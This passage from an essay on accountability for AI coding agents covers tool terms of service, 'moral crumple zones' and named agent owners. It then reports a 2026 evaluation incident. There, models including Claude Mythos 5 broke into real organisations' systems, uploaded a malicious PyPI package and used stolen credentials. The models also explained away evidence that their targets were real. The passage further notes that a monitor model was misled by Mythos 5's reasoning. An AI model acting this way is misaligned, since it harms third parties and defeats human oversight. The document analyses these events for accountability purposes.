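*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools. The documents generally let users keep the code that the tools produce and make users responsible for whether it is correct and legal. Replit and Cursor can also require users to cover the companies' losses from certain claims. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells customers that they use its services "solely at your own risk" and caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid.

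This rule was reasonable when a tool suggested a line of code and a programmer decided whether to keep it, because the programmer knew what the code was for and could test it before anyone relied on it. But the same rule applies however much the agent does alone. Treude objects that the documents treat delegating a task to an agent as merely using a tool. They also assume users can check the results, which becomes harder as agents do more. Treude suggests separating responsibility for starting a task, approving the plan, carrying it out and releasing the result.

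That proposal fits the plant's case better than the contracts do. The manager started the task but never saw the plan, and the software company decided which steps the night supervisor would see. A contract between the plant and the software company can settle which of them bears a loss, but not who owes an explanation to a fish farmer downstream who never agreed to it.

Users sometimes deserve most of the blame, because a user can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. That user is like the P who wants to poison the river, and agents that each saw only one request are like the unsuspecting A and B. A company that could have seen all the requests together has more to explain than one that saw only a single request, especially if it had reason to look for a pattern.

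### The nearest human

When nobody can blame the machine and the companies cite their contracts, the blame may fall on the person closest to the failure. Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who built it.

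Suppose an AI assistant asks a night supervisor for 300 approvals in a shift, and the two that matter appear an hour apart as "open valve 6" and "isolate unit 2". The log records that the supervisor approved both, but approving a step carries little responsibility if the screen hides what makes the step dangerous. More requests for approval can make this worse, because people stop reading them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend letting routine steps through and requiring real attention, such as a written justification, when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

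Companies often hear different advice, which is to name one human owner for every agent. This appeals for the same reason as naming one person for each task in an organisation. Depending on the powers that come with the title, the owner may be accountable for the agent or may just be the person chosen in advance to take the blame for failures they had little control over.

| | Named owner with real control | Moral crumple zone |
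|---|---|---|
| Choice | Decides what the agent may do | Inherits settings that others chose |
| Knowledge | Sees the whole plan and past failures | Sees one step at a time |
| Power to stop | Can suspend the agent without asking | Can object, but the work continues |
| Basis for blame | Failed to take reasonable steps | Name was on the approval |

Britain's rules for senior bankers belong in the left-hand column because regulators have to show that a manager did not take reasonable steps. The right-hand column includes cases such as a person named as the owner of 200 agents only to fill in a form.

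Giving each agent its own owner also repeats the mistake in the division claim. If one engineer owns the draining agent and another owns the servicing agent, each can show that their agent did its job, and nobody is accountable when the two agents' actions conflict. Someone with authority over both agents also has to be accountable for their combined effect. That person can be called the orchestrator's owner if they answer for its plans as well as for keeping it running.

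### The test that reached the real internet

A case from 2026 had several layers, although each run involved only one AI model. Anthropic was testing how well its models could break into computers. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and models broke into real organisations' systems.

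Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three incidents in tests built by a partner company, Irregular. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth. Anthropic was most concerned by the conduct of Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

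| Where the fault lay | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular together | They misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither noticed that it was open |
| Irregular's scenario | A fictional target had the same name as a real company's website |
| Anthropic's prompt | It denied that there was internet access and did not say which systems the model could attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It explained away strong evidence that the internet was real |
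| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it |
| An internal research model | It misread the evidence for most of the run, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models had been misinformed, and they wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning that favoured whatever let the model continue.

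Researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence in front of them. When they added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A better prompt might therefore have prevented that incident, so much of the fault lies with whoever wrote the prompt. Mythos 5 largely continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false statement about internet access is therefore a weaker excuse for Mythos 5, much as P's silence is a weaker excuse for A if A walked past a red lamp.

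The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures, because one partner built all four exercises. Anthropic accepts that isolating the tests properly would have prevented the incidents, but poor isolation need not have been the only fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions while being tested by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no misconfiguration explains those actions.

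People remain accountable for a model's conduct even when the model is at fault, because people trained it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not complete a task. It released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it found no single root cause. The model's share of the fault therefore traces back to the developer, as a poor worker's mistakes can trace back to whoever trained and hired them.

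The open connection resembles the case of the two departments that never compared their schedules. Each company apparently misunderstood what the other had arranged, and either could have checked. The people at both companies who had the authority to ask for a check would have what Erin Miller calls caretaker responsibility. Anthropic said that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which at least gives the affected organisations somebody to question. It described this as part of a "blameless" way of reviewing failures, which looks for causes instead of people to blame. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

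The assessment also shows that a model supervising another model can be misled by the other's reasoning. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, itself a language model, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it saw them without Mythos 5's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could read the reasoning, which led it to conclude that everything was simulated.
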